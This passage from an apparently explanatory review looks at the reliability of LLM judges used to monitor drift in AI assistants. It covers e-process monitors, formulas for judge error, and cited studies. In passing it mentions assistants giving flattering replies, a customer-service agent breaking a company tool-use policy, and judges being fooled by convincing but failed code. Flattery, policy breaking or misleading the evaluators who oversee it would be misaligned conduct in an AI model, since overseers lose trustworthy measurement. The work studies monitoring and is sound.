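*Who Drifted* tests the method on a public dataset of assistants' replies and another of summaries. Each simulated stream has 1,200 items, with a change after 300. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. On assistants' replies, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items after the switch. A separate comparison on the same data gives a detection rate of 97%, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. On summaries, the method detected the new judge in 50 of 60 runs and gave no verdict in the other ten.

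The new judge was more lenient, however, and the main e-process responds only to falling scores, so it was very unlikely to attribute the change to the assistant. A stricter judge is a harder case because it lowers scores. To test this, the researcher kept the same model but told it to be strict and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. With *W* set to 300, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistants' replies and in all 120 on summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores more. Shortening the wait to 50 reduced the figure for replies to 91.

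In half of those runs the assistant had also become worse, and under the rule "the judge changed" is still the correct verdict. Staff who took that verdict to mean that the assistant was fine would miss a real decline. They should conclude instead that they can't rely on the live scores until they have recalibrated the judge.

The monitor also has to rescore anchors often enough. When it had only 50 anchors and rescored one every 20 items, it attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge's scores had shifted.

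The common rolling test in *Who Drifted* is a z-test that compares the latest anchor scores with the baseline each time a new score arrives. On unchanged streams of assistants' replies, its false-alarm rate was 75%, compared with 3% for the e-process. In streams where the judge changed, the test raised 16 of its 60 alarms before the change. A conventional change detector, with its threshold tuned on unchanged data, kept false alarms to 8% but detected the more lenient judge only 8% of the time.

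The second e-process pools all topics, so it would be slow to detect a judge that had changed on only one topic, such as programming. The human scores can also become outdated if the company changes its standards.

Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so that a better judge can score it later. If the judge changes, the company can also have the new judge score the old replies and compare both periods on the same standard. This works only if the new judge is equally accurate on replies from both periods.

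### Whether a constant judge's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it scores, because blind spots and biases that are the same before and after a change cancel in the comparison. The exception is a change that falls entirely within a blind spot. As evidence, Kaplan cites the comparisons of a model with itself, which came out at zero.

Those comparisons can't show whether the judge's errors cancel when the replies are different, which the argument requires. As Kaplan explains in the earlier study, the expected difference in score between two sets of replies from the same model is zero for any judge, however biased. Even a judge that scored replies by their length would pass.

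Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from a standard formula for how errors affect a rate. Let *p* be the true share of flattering replies, *a* the share of flattering replies that the judge catches, and *b* the share of plain replies that it wrongly marks as flattering. Then

judged rate = *a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*)

If *a* and *b* stay the same, the judged rate changes by (*a* − *b*) times the true change. Constant errors therefore don't fully cancel. They preserve the direction of a change but make it look smaller. If either error rate depends on which version wrote the reply, the direction can be wrong too, as these invented cases show:

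| Situation | True rate | Flattery caught (*a*) | Plain replies marked (*b*) | Judged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5% | 80% | 3% | 6.85% |
| More flattery of the same kind | 8% | 80% | 3% | 9.16% |
| Warmer tone, no more flattery | 5% | 80% | 5% | 8.75% |
| More flattery, but subtler | 8% | 50% | 3% | 6.76% |

The judge is the same in all four rows. In the third row, it wrongly counts some of the new warmth as flattery, which produces an apparent rise of almost 2 points. In the fourth, a real rise of 3 points appears as a slight fall.

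Errors of this kind occur in practice. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, followed up with different prompts, and used an automatic scorer to count unsupported claims. The scorer agreed with a reference model on 92.4% of 288 responses. But the share of sound responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the follow-up prompt, though each figure comes from only a few dozen responses. In a larger sample, the scorer's labels seemed to show that expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral follow-up. The reference labels showed a rise of 2.3 points, which could be chance.

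Crayton compared prompts rather than versions of a model. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested the claim more directly, using 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents. Three judges assessed whether each agent's code fixed a software issue, and Li compared their verdicts with test results. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors detectably favoured one version. The judges' verdicts indicated eight improvements that the tests could not establish. On average, the judged difference between two versions was off by 3.8 points.

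All three judges also accepted failed code more often when it came from a more capable agent. On the same issues, the rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the other half. More convincing mistakes may therefore make a new version look better than it is.

Li's most striking reversal involved two customer-service agents. Based on the final state of the shop's database, the agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate 9 points higher than the one using GPT-4o. With GPT-6 Sol as the judge, GPT-4o came out 17.8 points ahead. Claude often broke the company's policy against using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. The judge penalized this, which may have been correct under that policy, but the database check didn't measure it. Because the two measures applied different standards, this difference in the agents' habits reversed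 their ranking.

Judge errors are unlikely to explain Kaplan's central result. A fall of 30 points is far larger than the typical error in Li's study, and a second judge from a different model family also found a large fall with reasoning off and none with it on. Judge errors could explain a drift of 3 points, which Kaplan's design can distinguish from chance but which is smaller than the average error Li found. Assessing code is probably harder than recognizing self-interest, so Kaplan's judge may well be more accurate, but comparing a model with itself can't confirm that.

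One possible remedy is to measure *a* and *b* on labelled replies from the old version and use them to correct the new rate:

corrected rate = (judged rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

This correction removes the shrinkage but magnifies any change in the judge's error rates. In the warmer-tone example, the corrected rate is 7.5%, so an apparent rise of 1.9 points becomes 2.5 points. The effect is larger with weaker judges. In Li's study, *a* − *b* was typically only 0.19 to 0.38, and correcting the new version with the old version's error rates increased the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5. In one case involving biology questions, Fiedler found that reusing one model's calibration for another gave a confident answer in the wrong direction.

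Anchors can't detect this problem either, because they contain none of the new version's replies. Li therefore recommends having people or tests check a random sample of the same tasks for both versions. People would have to label about 1,500 plain replies from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the share a judge wrongly marks has risen from 3% to 5%. Adding the judge's verdicts saves little labour, since in Li's coding study they narrowed the margin of error by only about 5% when 80 tasks had been checked. Li suggests using the judge mainly to decide which comparisons are worth checking by hand.
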